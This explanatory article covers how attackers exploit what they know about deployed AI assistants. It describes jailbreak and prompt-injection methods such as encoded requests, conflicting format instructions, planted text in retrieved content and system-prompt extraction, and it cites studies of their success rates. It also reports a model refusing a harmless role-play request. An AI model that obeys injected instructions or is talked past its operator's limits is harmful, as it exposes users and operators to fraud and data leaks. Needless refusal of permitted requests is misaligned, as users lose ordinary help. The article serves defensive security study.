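# What attackers know about a deployed AI assistant: how its scope and intended behaviour shape jailbreaks, and what operators can withhold

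## The parts of a deployed assistant and what an outsider can know about them

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The same model can translate a contract, write code or chat about history, but few companies want a help desk assistant to do all of that. So a company takes a model, usually one built by another firm, and adds instructions, data, software tools and safeguards to make an assistant that does one kind of work. Some people try to make the assistant do what the company wants to prevent, such as producing dangerous material or revealing another customer's records. An input that succeeds is called a jailbreak. Attackers plan their attempts using what they have learned about the system, and the company can partly control how much they learn.

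Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, calls a business that builds a product on them an operator, as distinct from the end user who types into that product. An operator may know little about how the model was made, and the model's developer may know little about how the operator uses it.

### From model to product

An invented travel company has a booking assistant on its website. The assistant can search for trips, read a customer's bookings and issue refunds of up to £200. The company pays for access to someone else's model through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another.

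Each conversation opens with the system prompt, the operator's standing instructions, which the customer normally never sees. The travel company's version might give the assistant a name, confine it to travel and explain when a customer qualifies for a refund. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document on how the company wants its models to behave, treats a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with its source. OpenAI reserves the word "system" for its own messages and calls the operator's a "developer" message, though most other writers call the operator's text the system prompt. A message's source determines its authority. OpenAI's rules override the developer's instructions, which override the user's, and text returned by a tool has no authority unless a higher instruction grants it some. OpenAI trains its models to follow this ranking, but concedes that the models in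 its products do not yet fully follow the document.

The model also needs facts that its training did not supply, such as this week's fares. The company's software looks up relevant documents and pastes them into the model's input, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. To do more than talk, the assistant needs tools, which are programs that the model can call. The operator's message lists them and explains what each one does and how to word a request. Suppose a customer asks for a refund for a cancelled ferry. The model writes a request to the booking tool, and ordinary software runs the search and adds the result to the conversation. The model reads the result and writes a second request to the refund tool. The payment goes through, and the model tells the customer. A system that works in loops like this is called an agent. Hossain, Hossain and Ansari (2026), in *On Understanding,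 Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models*, reserve the term for systems that take in outside data, plan over several steps, call tools and update their state or memory.

Guardrails are checks on what enters or leaves the model, and they are separate from the model's own training. The travel company might screen incoming messages with a small classifier and block any reply that contains a card number. *SoK* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 272 papers on prompt security, uses the term more broadly to include the system prompt. The narrower sense is more useful here because an attacker can read the whole system prompt and still not know that a filter exists.

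The last part is the assistant's permissions, which determine whose bookings the search tool will open and what the payments service will accept. If the £200 refund limit is only a sentence in the system prompt, the model will usually follow it, but an attacker can talk the model out of it. Code in the payments service can enforce the limit by blocking a £201 refund whatever request the model sends. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argued for limits enforced in code in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* in December 2025. He estimates the possible damage by imagining that the attacker has direct access to the assistant's tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026) note in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent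 that is allowed to change a database.

### Six things an outsider might know

Someone outside the travel company could know about any of these:

1. The underlying model: who makes it and which version the company uses. With that, an attacker can buy access to the same model and practise on it in private.
2. The instructions, either word for word or in substance. A customer who has noticed that the assistant will not discuss anything but travel already knows part of the system prompt.
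3. The guardrails: whether there are any, what they look for, and what happens when one trips.
4. The tools, which covers their names, the inputs they need and the limits in their code. The bare fact that a refund tool exists marks the assistant as a way to get money.
5. The data it reaches. Customers' bookings are worth stealing. Hotel descriptions are not, but hotels write them, so they offer a way in.
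6. Its users, meaning who they are and what they tend to ask. This matters most to an attacker who wants to reach those users through the assistant.

An outsider can know more or less about each item, and some of what they believe will be out of date or wrong. The operator may not be able to hide all six. For example, anyone who has had a refund from the assistant knows that it gives refunds.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

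Simon Willison (2024), the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, has complained that people use it when they mean jailbreaking. He defines prompt injection as an attack that mixes untrusted text into a prompt that the application's developer wrote and trusts, and jailbreaking as an attempt to subvert the safety filters inside the model. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), uses "jailbreak" more broadly for attacks on restrictions on a model's output, including restrictions imposed through the system prompt. The broader definition suits deployed products, where many of the rules come from the operator.

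The two terms overlap because they describe different aspects of an attack. "Jailbreak" refers to the result, a broken restriction. "Prompt injection" refers to the route, in which the system wrongly treats some text as an instruction. If a customer coaxes the booking assistant into writing malware, that is a jailbreak but not a prompt injection, because the assistant hasn't mistaken the customer's words for anyone else's. If the customer types a fake notice from the finance department that raises the refund limit, that is an attempted direct prompt injection, and it is also a jailbreak if the assistant grants a refund above the real limit. If a hotel owner adds a line to her hotel's description, aimed at any AI system that reads it, and the assistant starts recommending her hotel to everyone, that is an indirect prompt injection, and it harms customers who made an ordinary request for a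 recommendation.

All of this is possible because the model receives a single stream of text. David C contrasts prompt injection with SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent this by sending commands and data to the database separately. A language model only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) and has no built-in distinction between an instruction and a document, and he doubts that prompt injection will ever have a comparable fix. OpenAI uses its ranking of messages to try to teach models the distinction through training, which can produce a strong tendency at best.

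The customer sees every reply and can use it to revise the next attempt, which makes him what researchers call an adaptive attacker. The hotel owner may never see what the assistant does with her text. She has to guess what customers will ask, whether the search will find her page, and which tools are available at that moment. NIST lists the ability to send queries and the ability to alter outside material as separate capabilities, but one person can have both. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang expect a realistic attacker to begin as an ordinary user and later plant text on a web page. The hotel owner could also use the assistant as a customer.

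### Access and knowledge

Researchers usually classify attackers by whether they have black-box, grey-box or white-box access to the model. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) defines these terms for outside auditors, but the definitions fit attackers equally well. Black-box access means sending inputs and studying outputs. White-box access means full access to the model's weights (the numbers that training produced) and intermediate calculations, and the ability to train it further. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as an API that also returns the probability of each candidate word.

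They also describe "outside-the-box" access, which gives an auditor contextual information such as documentation, source code, deployment details and the results of internal tests. This category is separate from the scale because it is independent of the other kinds of access. An auditor can have all the paperwork without being able to query the model, and would need more than the complete weights to assess how the developer chose the training data.

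NIST defines white-box and black-box attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system, whereas Hong and colleagues define them by the attacker's access to it. A "black-box" result may therefore come from an attacker who knew almost nothing, or from one who knew the whole system prompt but could use only a chat window. The access definition is more useful because an attacker's knowledge can then vary independently.

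A contractor who wrote the travel company's system prompt and has since left would still remember the refund rules, the names of the tools and what the filter misses, but she would have only a customer's access. A student elsewhere might download an open-weight model that happens to be the one behind the booking assistant. He could inspect every weight and search for weaknesses mathematically, and what he finds may carry over to the live product. But his white-box access covers only the model, and he knows nothing about the refund tool or perhaps even the travel company.

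### Measuring how often attacks work

The standard measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the attacker's goal is met. Hong and colleagues stress that this rate depends on the target model, the defence, the sample of requests and the person or system judging the outcome, as well as on the attack method.

Even the definition of a case can change the measured success rate of an attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) tests seven attack templates on each of 130 pairings of a user's task with an attacker's goal, which makes 910 trials, and counts a pairing as lost if any of the seven works. Suppose, for illustration, that each template succeeded on 13 pairings and no two succeeded on the same one. The success rate would then be 10% per trial but 70% per pairing. The per-pairing rate is closer to what a persistent attacker could achieve.

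A low rate can also be misleading. In the same tests, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, had a rate of zero under its default prompt. But in the logs it often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete, so some of its apparent resistance was inaction. To measure resistance alone, the researchers gave it a prompt that encouraged it to act without asking for clarification.

### The AgentDojo test bed

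Many of the figures in this field come from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which tests agents against indirect prompt injection in four simulated workplaces with 74 tools in all. Each workplace has a set of ordinary user tasks and a shorter list of attacker's goals. The security test cases pair every task with every goal in the same workplace.

| Domain | Tools | User tasks | Attacker's goals | Security cases |
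|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messaging, web pages) | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The travel domain resembles the booking assistant. In one user task, the agent must reserve the cheapest top-rated hotel in London. One attacker's goal is to make it book the most expensive hotel in Paris instead. The test bed places the attacker's text in data the agent will read during its task, such as an email or a web page. The agent then runs, choosing which tools to call, and a short program compares the simulated world before and after to check whether the Paris booking was made. Debenedetti and colleagues used a program rather than a language model as the judge because a successful injection might hijack the model too.

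The test bed yields three measures: how many user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks, how many it completes under attack without harmful side effects, and how often the attacker's goal is achieved. The first helps interpret the third, because an agent may resist attacks only because it is bad at completing tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, probably because weak ones often failed at the attacker's task even when they followed the injected instructions. Success rates also varied widely by setting. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4o in the Slack domain succeeded in 92% of cases, perhaps because attackers there control much of what the tools return. One travel goal, which combined an expensive booking with emailing out the user's personal details, was never achieved. Attackers can also use prior knowledge, such as the victim's name,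 though in these first tests correct names raised success rates very little.

Researchers still use AgentDojo heavily. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) runs 13 models from six providers through it. AgentDojo results from different papers may not be comparable, because some papers use only part of the benchmark. *SecPO* (2026), for example, uses just 80 pairings from three of the four domains for its adaptive attacks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also identifies a flaw in the benchmark's design. Some injections overwrite information that the user's task requires, such as the contents of a bill that the agent has to pay, so the agent fails the task even if it ignores the attacker completely. The AgentDyn extension adds 60 harder user tasks and 560 security cases, according to *PI-Hunter* (2026).

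AgentDojo also confines each attack to a single session, as *Bad Memory* (2026) points out. If the booking assistant kept notes on its customers between visits, a planted instruction could get into those notes and take effect weeks later, which AgentDojo doesn't test.

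## How a system's purpose and training decide what an attacker aims at

The operator's intended use for a system determines which outcomes count as successful attacks on it. For example, someone who gets a restaurant's ordering assistant to write a short computer program has made the restaurant pay for something it never meant to offer, while ChatGPT is meant to fulfil the same request.

### What counts as a successful attack

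A general-purpose chatbot has hardly any off-topic subjects, so its attackers mostly want material that the developer has trained it to refuse. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) call these outputs "restricted behaviors". They define an attack as an altered version of a request that the model is trained to refuse, and count it as successful if the model gives an on-topic answer to the original request. They did not score the answers for accuracy, so an attack they counted as successful may still have given the attacker nothing useful.

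A personal assistant reads its user's email, keeps the calendar and may spend money. The attacker is often someone other than the user, and may want something the assistant does every day. Forwarding an invoice is correct if the user asks for it but is a leak if the request was hidden in an incoming email, so the action alone doesn't show whether an attack has succeeded. Similarly, one attacker in AgentDojo wants the agent to book an expensive Paris hotel, which would be correct if the user had asked for it.

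A domain-specific agent such as the travel company's booking assistant can go wrong in more ways because its operator has ruled out much that would be acceptable elsewhere. The mildest failure is an off-topic answer. In December 2025 someone got the chatbot on the clothing retailer Gap's website to answer questions about sex toys and Nazi Germany. McLaughlin and Holmes's *Corporate Chatbots Gone Wild* reports that Sierra, the start-up whose software ran the chatbot, apologised to Gap. According to the research firm EMARKETER, Sierra said its abuse detection had caught all the other attempts but missed this one because the agent's guardrails were "inadvertently misconfigured". A general chatbot would answer most questions about Nazi Germany, which were a problem at Gap only because it sells clothes.

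Off-topic answers can also be valuable to the person who gets them. CX Foundation's *Chipotle's Customer Service AI Agent Goes Off the Rails* (2026) describes how users got the restaurant chain's assistant to answer coding questions. Gizmodo's *Should You Hijack a Corporate AI Chatbot for Free Tokens?* reports that developers then connected the assistant to a coding tool to get free computing, until Chipotle blocked this.

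Even without tools, the booking assistant could also make a false commitment, such as promising compensation that the company does not pay. *The Bot Gave Away the Store* (Hinojosa) discusses a social media post about a small British business whose chatbot had no authority to give discounts. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading it to create a discount and then raise it to 80%, and used the code on an order worth thousands of pounds, which the business cancelled. That post is the only source for the story. Chatbots also make unwanted offers without any attacker. *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It* (Hughes, 2026) covers a car dealer that withdrew its chatbot's offer because it was too generous.

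The most serious failure is an unauthorised transaction. Even when code enforces a £200 refund limit, an attacker who knows the limit will ask for less. The code would allow a £180 refund to a customer whose ferry sailed on time, unless it also checked the sailing time.

Some security specialists think only failures of this last kind should be called vulnerabilities. In December 2025 the British firm Pen Test Partners published four flaws in the public chatbot of the train operator Eurostar, including a way around its guardrails. mldangelo, a developer who works on the testing tool Promptfoo, replied that most of them were not vulnerabilities. The testers had not read another customer's data, changed a booking or issued a refund, and bypassing the guardrails of a help chatbot with no tools only produces different text. Customers' information stayed behind a login, according to City AM's *Eurostar's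 new AI chatbot left customers exposed*. Asking what an attacker could read or change is a sensible test of how much data or money is at risk, but it leaves out Gap's embarrassment and the computing that Chipotle gave away, which operators also care about.

### What purpose, tools and refusals give away

An attacker who knows a system's purpose can tell which requests will look normal. A travel company gets refund requests all day, and a dishonest request may read exactly like an honest one, so a filter strict enough to stop it would also turn away genuine customers. A request for malware, by contrast, stands out immediately. The attacker can therefore look for something valuable among the tasks the assistant already performs.

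Attackers can also use this knowledge to disguise a forbidden request as part of the system's own subject, but this works less reliably. *Breaking the Black Box* describes how the security company SentinelOne tested an education chatbot run by a government office, without seeing its instructions. The chatbot refused a forbidden request presented as material for a civics class. The testers did better with requests that resembled software development, which was unrelated to the chatbot's purpose but which the underlying model had presumably learned to help with. This is one vendor's account of one system, and it gives no success rates.

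An attacker can tell from an assistant's tools what is worth taking. Many support chatbots will email a customer a transcript of the conversation, so they can send mail from the company's own address, which recipients trust. Security researcher Inti De Ceukelaire found that some chatbots did not properly check who was asking, and he could get them to send other people what amounted to phishing emails. Heaton (2026), in *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, reports that De Ceukelaire earned over $50,000 in rewards from a few weekends of testing customer service chatbots.

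An attacker's most valuable target is sometimes a connection that the operator did not think of as a tool. In 2025, researchers found that they could use Lenovo's support chatbot to steal session cookies, the small files that keep a person logged in to a website. OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) attributes this to prompt injection combined with a conventional web flaw, which Lenovo has since fixed. The attacker needed to know how the website displayed the chatbot's replies, and could not have learned that from knowing the chatbot was for customer support.

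Refusals show where the limits are, and their wording can show what kind of limits they are. When SentinelOne's testers asked the education chatbot for something off-topic, it restated its purpose. It also refused a request about hacking placed inside a fictional story, so the testers concluded that it was judging what the user wanted and not just looking for forbidden words. In response to some other requests, it said that it did not have the information, not that it was unwilling to give it. The testers took this to mean that the limit came from the documents the chatbot could access, so rewording the request would not get past it.

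The testers also noticed that the chatbot answered questions about how it worked as though it were talking to a child. They later extracted a near-verbatim version of the system prompt, which contained an instruction to do that. They had inferred one of the operator's rules by watching how the chatbot behaved.

### What safety training leaves uncovered

An attacker who knows nothing about a particular product can also make guesses from how developers generally train models. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents. The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful ones. In the best-known account of why such guesses work, Wei and colleagues proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses in this process, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

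Training rewards the model for continuing text plausibly, doing what the user asks, and refusing harmful requests, and these objectives can compete. An attacker can add a harmless-looking instruction about the form of the answer that is difficult to follow while also refusing. The model then has to give up one of these objectives, and sometimes it gives up refusing.

To check that the conflict was what made the attacks succeed, the researchers changed the added instructions so they no longer made refusal awkward. On GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, the change cut one attack's success rate on harmful requests from 22% to 6% and another's from 25% to zero.

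Mismatched generalization occurs because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests it has never learned to refuse. The researchers' clearest example was text in a standard computer encoding, which made the more capable model easier to attack. GPT-4 could read the encoded text, and one attack that relied on it succeeded on 34% of the requests. The same attack succeeded on 3% with the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo, which mostly could not understand the messages.

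The main experiment tried 30 methods on 32 harmful requests that came from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own safety testing or closely resembled requests used there. Asked directly, GPT-4 answered 3% of them and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered none. The most effective single method, which combined several simpler ones, got GPT-4 to answer 94%, and the best result on Claude was 84%. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. The researchers then tried the three best methods on 317 new requests, and at least one of the three worked on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude.

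Claude resisted every attack based on role play, apparently because Anthropic had trained it against them. It even refused a harmless request presented as role play. It was still vulnerable to other methods, and an attacker who knew about this training could have started with those.

Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not fix either weakness. The training method that OpenAI published for InstructGPT, and on which it based GPT-4, penalises the model for moving far from the original model and for getting worse at predicting ordinary text. These penalties compete with safety at any model size. Larger models also acquire new abilities, each of which safety training has to cover. Wei and colleagues concluded that safeguards need to be about as sophisticated as the model they protect. For example, a simple filter can't flag an encoded message that it can't read, even when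 the model behind it can read and answer it.

They could not inspect how GPT-4 or Claude was trained, so their evidence for the explanation is indirect. They also gave the GPT models only a one-line system prompt calling the model a helpful assistant, so the experiment did not test a scope set by an operator. The reasoning seems to apply even more strongly to scope. A developer trains its model to refuse to help with weapons, but has no reason to train it to refuse to write a poem and has never seen the travel company's refund policy. General training to obey operators gives the company's rules some support, but otherwise they depend on the system prompt and whatever the company has built around the model.

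### What later work has confirmed and changed

Researchers still use the two categories. For example, *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) sorts attacks by them. This shows that the categories are convenient, but not that the explanation is right.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary which prompts safety training covers. In *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026), safety tuning on some kinds of prompt made a model more vulnerable to most of the kinds left out. Shida, Imai and Kansa report in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) that a combination of known techniques succeeded against gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, in five of seven categories of harmful request, while a single technique succeeded in one. Both results fit the idea that models learn to refuse particular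 patterns rather than harmful requests in general. The second is a small test of one model, and it might also mean that complicated requests leave the model less able to apply its rules.

*SafeWork-R1* (2025) tested models against attacks from both categories and found that openly available models with systematic safety training could resist them well. The success rates from 2023 are therefore no guide to current models, although gaps in coverage remain. Attacks spread over several turns, which Wei and colleagues had left as an open question, were still harder for most models to resist. A customer seeking a discount could attempt such an attack, since an hour of conversation allows many turns.

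*A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two-part explanation a prominent hypothesis and says that the reasons for particular failures are still not well understood. It refines the explanation by asking which domains of language each stage of training covered. This question is more useful to an attacker because it suggests where to look for weaknesses.

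### From discovery to prompt crafting in MITRE ATLAS

Security teams have a standard description of how attackers use such knowledge in *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains the catalogue and revised it in May 2026. *ATLAS* groups attackers' methods ("techniques") by the purposes they serve ("tactics").

Reconnaissance is the tactic of gathering information to plan an attack. An attacker might read an organisation's research papers or its engineers' blog posts to learn which technologies it uses and for what. In the discovery tactic, attackers work out what they can control in a system and how it could help them. According to the catalogue, AI agents can be valuable targets because they commonly have more permissions than ordinary user accounts.

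Two MITRE techniques connect this information to the attack. In *Discover LLM System Information*, attackers look for the system prompt, characters that have a special meaning to the model, and keywords that indicate what functions are available. They may find these in a configuration file or get them by talking to the system. According to MITRE, they want them in order to understand what the system can do and to write better malicious prompts. In *LLM Prompt Crafting*, attackers use what they have learned to get past the defences, and revise the prompt until it works consistently.

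An attacker might learn from the company's engineering blog which model the booking assistant uses, and from the assistant itself that it can issue refunds. He could then practise on that model before attacking the company's assistant. ATLAS describes this kind of preparation as difficult to mitigate, since some of it happens offline. The two entries describe the steps but give no success rates, so they don't show how much the discovery step improves an attacker's chances. The section "How much knowledge of the system helps an attacker" covers experiments that measure this.

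### What custom GPTs exposed

Custom GPTs are versions of ChatGPT that anyone can set up for a particular purpose and offer to other users in OpenAI's store. A builder writes instructions and can add reference files, built-in tools such as web browsing, and connections to outside services. The booking assistant is made mostly of these same parts, so custom GPTs are a convenient place to see what a user can find out about an assistant like it.

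Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the top-ranked GPTs in each category of the store with only an ordinary user's access. A single plain request got 80.2% of them to output their instructions. The most effective published technique then worked on 84.2% of those that had resisted. Requests for details of the tools and reference files succeeded every time, across three built-in tools, 40 connections to outside services and 24 files. Builders had apparently made some effort to protect their instructions but none to protect their tools or files.

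The instructions also served as an inventory. From them, the researchers could work out which components each GPT had:

- More than three quarters used built-in tools, and 54% used nothing else.
- About a third connected to outside services.
- Only five GPTs had reference files.
- About 9% had instructions and no other components.

An attacker could use the same information to pick out the GPTs that can do something in the outside world.

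The researchers next tried to make GPTs misuse their built-in tools, for example to draw a violent picture or list the system's files. Plain requests worked on 40.5% of them on average. Among the GPTs that refused, two well-known older jailbreaks never worked, while the best of the other techniques worked on 75.8% on average. Wu and colleagues think OpenAI had probably trained its models on the older jailbreaks. If so, this is the uneven coverage that Wei and colleagues described, with different gaps.

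Instructions placed in outside content or in an uploaded file succeeded even more often, on average 92.2% and 95.4% of the time. The researchers infer that the defences are weaker against instructions that do not come directly from the user. That would be a problem for personal assistants, which read a lot of text written by other people. But the figures probably overstate how often a stranger's hidden instructions would succeed, because in these tests the user told the GPT to open the content and follow the instructions in it. A personal assistant's user would normally ask for a summary of an email, without telling the assistant to obey it.

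## The case for withholding information about the system

The security industry often advises operators to reveal as little as possible about how their AI systems work. The reasoning is that attackers have limited time and money, and those who know less about a system waste more of both. This argument only requires that secrecy make attacks take more time or money, or make them less likely to work, even if it never makes them impossible.

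### What security organisations advise

The first of the 37 defensive measures in the ATLAS catalogue is to "limit the public release of technical information about the AI stack" behind a product. MITRE explains that attackers can use technical knowledge to choose targets and tailor attacks to them. The advice also covers researchers' names, office locations and department structures, because an outsider could infer technical details from them.

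OWASP, a non-profit organisation that advises software developers, recommends in the *General controls* part of its AI security guide that companies give attackers less information to use when selecting and tailoring attacks, "thereby lowering the probability of a successful attack". It suggests that companies consider whether technical articles could help attackers before publishing them, keep technical details out of the system's output, and take into account that attackers know some technologies less well than others. It adds that companies must weigh these precautions against the need to be open about how their AI works.

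HITRUST, which certifies companies' information security, requires companies to follow this advice, but only for systems whose model architecture the company keeps confidential. The travel company rents its model from another firm, so the requirement probably wouldn't apply. MITRE's advice against releasing training data and model architectures also suits companies that build their own models. The travel company has less to hide, mainly which model it uses, its system prompt, its tools and its filters.

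The trade publication SC Media tells operators to "guard the system prompt like it's an API key", the secret code that gives a program access to a paid service. It credits OWASP with similar advice, although OWASP's 2025 list of the main risks takes a different position, which the next section covers. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alibaba and Baidu, which host chatbots that other people build, class prompt leaks as medium-severity vulnerabilities. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) puts such leaks in the same standard category of software weakness as other exposures of sensitive information.

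### How ignorance costs an attacker

Suppose someone wants the booking assistant to pay him a refund he isn't owed. If he doesn't know the refund rules, he has to guess what a valid claim looks like, and many of his guesses will be wrong. Each guess takes time and leaves a record the company can examine. If he had read the rules, he could write one plausible claim.

Knowing the prompt can also lead an attacker to a weakness elsewhere in the system. Yang and colleagues cite a reported flaw in Windsurf, an AI coding agent. Attackers could use what they learned from its leaked prompt to misuse a poorly protected tool and steal sensitive configuration files. The underlying fault was the tool's poor protection, but an attacker who didn't know about the tool would have had to find it first.

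Failed attempts can also get an attacker caught. MITRE notes that keeping logs can discourage attackers who want to stay hidden. For example, OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) accuses a competitor, Pathway Medical, of trying dozens of times to extract the system prompt of OpenEvidence's medical chatbot for doctors, using an account opened in a real clinician's name. OpenEvidence could quote many of the messages word for word. It demanded that Pathway stop, began blocking the account, and sued. These are one side's allegations. Even if they are true, the attempts went on for many months, and OpenEvidence could not tell how much Pathway had obtained.

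### The expected cost of a success

A short calculation captures the argument. Suppose that each attempt costs the attacker *c*, counting his time, any fees and the trouble of opening accounts, and that it works with probability *p*. If the attempts are independent, he needs 1/*p* of them on average, so the expected cost of one success is:

*c* / *p*

Secrecy lowers *p*, the probability that an attempt works. If *p* is *p*₁ for an attacker who knows the system and *p*₀ for one who doesn't, secrecy multiplies the average number of attempts needed for a success by *p*₁/*p*₀. The table shows this for two attackers, using invented numbers. The last row assumes that each failed attempt has a 5% chance of getting the attacker permanently blocked. The attacker's chance of succeeding before being blocked is *p* / (*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)).

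| | Knows the system prompt | Doesn't know it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that an attempt works | 20% | 2% |
| Average number of attempts needed | 5 | 50 |
| Expected cost at £2 an attempt | £10 | £100 |
| Chance of success before a block | 83% | 29% |

In this example secrecy raises the cost of a successful attack from £10 to £100, so it deters only attackers whose reward falls between those amounts. It would protect a £50 voucher but not a £180 refund, which is worth pursuing at either cost. The range shrinks if a successful attack works repeatedly, because the attacker can spread the cost of finding it over many refunds.

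The ratio also doesn't show how large the costs are. If software generates the attempts at a penny each, the expected costs fall to 5p and 50p. Secrecy still multiplies the cost by ten, but 50p would deter hardly anyone. An operator who wants secrecy to deter attackers therefore also needs each attempt to cost more than a trivial amount.

### When attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of working, regardless of earlier attempts. Real attempts often break this assumption, which can favour either the operator or the attacker.

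One reason is that an attack may work every time on some systems and never on others. Suppose a method always works on half of all assistants and always fails on the rest. Its average success rate is 50%, so the formula predicts two attempts per success, but the attacker actually succeeds on the first attempt or never. If he knew which kind of assistant he faced, he could avoid the wasted attempts or try something else.

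Attackers also learn from failure, as SentinelOne's testers did from the education chatbot's refusals. If the ignorant attacker in the table raised his chance of success by two percentage points with every attempt (2%, then 4%, then 6%), he would need about 8.5 attempts on average instead of 50. His expected cost would fall from £100 to £17, removing most of the benefit of secrecy. The hotel owner may never see what her planted text does, so secrecy should hinder her for longer than someone in a chat window.

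The operator can learn from failed attempts too. After a run of suspicious refund claims, the travel company might block the customer or tighten its checks, making later attempts less likely to work. This helps the operator most when the attacker knows little about the system, because he makes more failed attempts for the company to notice.

Finally, an attacker who knows which model the assistant uses can practise on it in private, so the operator never sees the failed attempts. MITRE warns that limiting the number of requests may not stop attacks that need only a few or that attackers prepare on an offline copy. OWASP's *Input threats* describes many attacks as "dramatically easier" for someone with access to a model's attributes. It advises limiting access and output, but adds that these measures may not help if the attacker can use the same model or a similar one. Hiding the model's identity,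 if the operator can manage it, could therefore matter more than hiding some of the instructions.

### Secrecy as one layer of defence

Security specialists often use "security through obscurity" as an insult for a system that is safe only while nobody knows how it works. Miessler (2009), in *Secrecy (Obscurity) is a Valid Security Layer*, agrees that such a system is badly designed but argues that secrecy can strengthen a system that already has decent controls. One of his examples, in *Disambiguation of Security and Obscurity*, is a tank's camouflage, which makes the tank harder to find. If someone does find it, the armour still protects the crew.

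In the same essay, Miessler argues that Kerckhoffs's principle addressed systems that depend entirely on one secret. Under that principle, a system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about its design except a changeable key. Miessler reads this as a rule against relying on secrecy alone, so operators can still use secrecy as an extra measure. Smith (2022), in *Effective Security by Obscurity*, likewise calls obscurity a desirable supplement to other measures.

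Even people who warn against relying on obscurity often concede that it has some value. Cisco's post *miscreants and the principle of least effort* advises against depending on it but says it has "some merit". Attackers look for the most targets for the least effort, so a company can gain by running a service somewhere they don't expect it. Obscurity may just send attackers to another company, which is good enough for the operator but does little for everyone else.

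Secrecy can add to the effect of other measures. In the cost formula, a limit on requests raises *c* and secrecy lowers *p*. If the limit doubles the cost of an attempt and secrecy halves its chance of working, a success costs four times as much. Secrecy adds nothing where another layer already blocks the attack completely, as the payments service does with refunds above £200, but it can help with attacks that the other layers let through, such as a false claim for £180.

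An operator can also give attackers false information. OWASP suggests decoys, such as documents left exposed on purpose that lead to a fake system where the company can watch whoever enters. The travel company could mention a non-existent staff tool in a document that no customer has reason to read. Anyone who later asked the assistant to use that tool would stand out in the logs, so believing the decoy could leave an attacker worse off than knowing nothing.

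### Trade secrets

Some operators would hide their system prompts even if doing so had no effect on jailbreaks. MITRE D3FEND's *Extract LLM System Prompt* describes prompts as valuable intellectual property and part of a provider's competitive advantage. OpenEvidence's complaint calls the system prompt one of the company's "crown jewels". OpenEvidence argues that a company writes its prompt after studying the market, its users and its competitors, so a rival who copies the prompt benefits from that work without doing it.

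A leaked prompt directly harms a company that is worried about copying. If the worry is jailbreaks, the leak brings an attacker closer to causing harm, but the attacker still has to get past the model and the other safeguards. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) mentions both concerns, noting that a stolen prompt can expose a company's strategies and internal procedures as well as its safety mechanisms.

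Most of what leaks seems to be more useful for copying an application than for attacking it. Yang and colleagues examined the leaked prompts of applications on six platforms, and every one contained the application's task and operating rules, which a competitor could use to clone it. About 5% revealed how the application used its tools and organised its work. Passwords, access keys and similar secrets appeared in 1.6%, including a key to a mapping service in the prompt of a popular travel-planning application. The researchers warn that attackers could design attacks around internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and injections, but only 0.8% of the prompts contained any.

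Companies also have a legal reason for secrecy. In the United States, information counts as a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. In Yang and colleagues' study, about 52% of the developers whose prompts leaked had included instructions to protect them. Those instructions didn't stop the leaks, but they might still help a company argue in court that it had tried to keep its prompt secret.

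Whether such an argument would succeed is unclear. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2025) asks whether details that a model freely provides can still be a trade secret. Pathway argued that questioning a chatbot through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to an article on the legal site JD Supra. In *Trade Secrets 2026*, the lawyers Gershenson and Pope (2026) describe a counterargument from ordinary software, where a program's source code can remain a trade secret after the company distributes the finished program to the public.

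OpenEvidence compares testing a rival's chatbot to tasting a rival's soft drink, which it considers fair, and extracting the prompt to sneaking into the factory for the recipe. But a customer can infer some of an assistant's rules by using it, just as anyone who tastes a drink learns something about the recipe.

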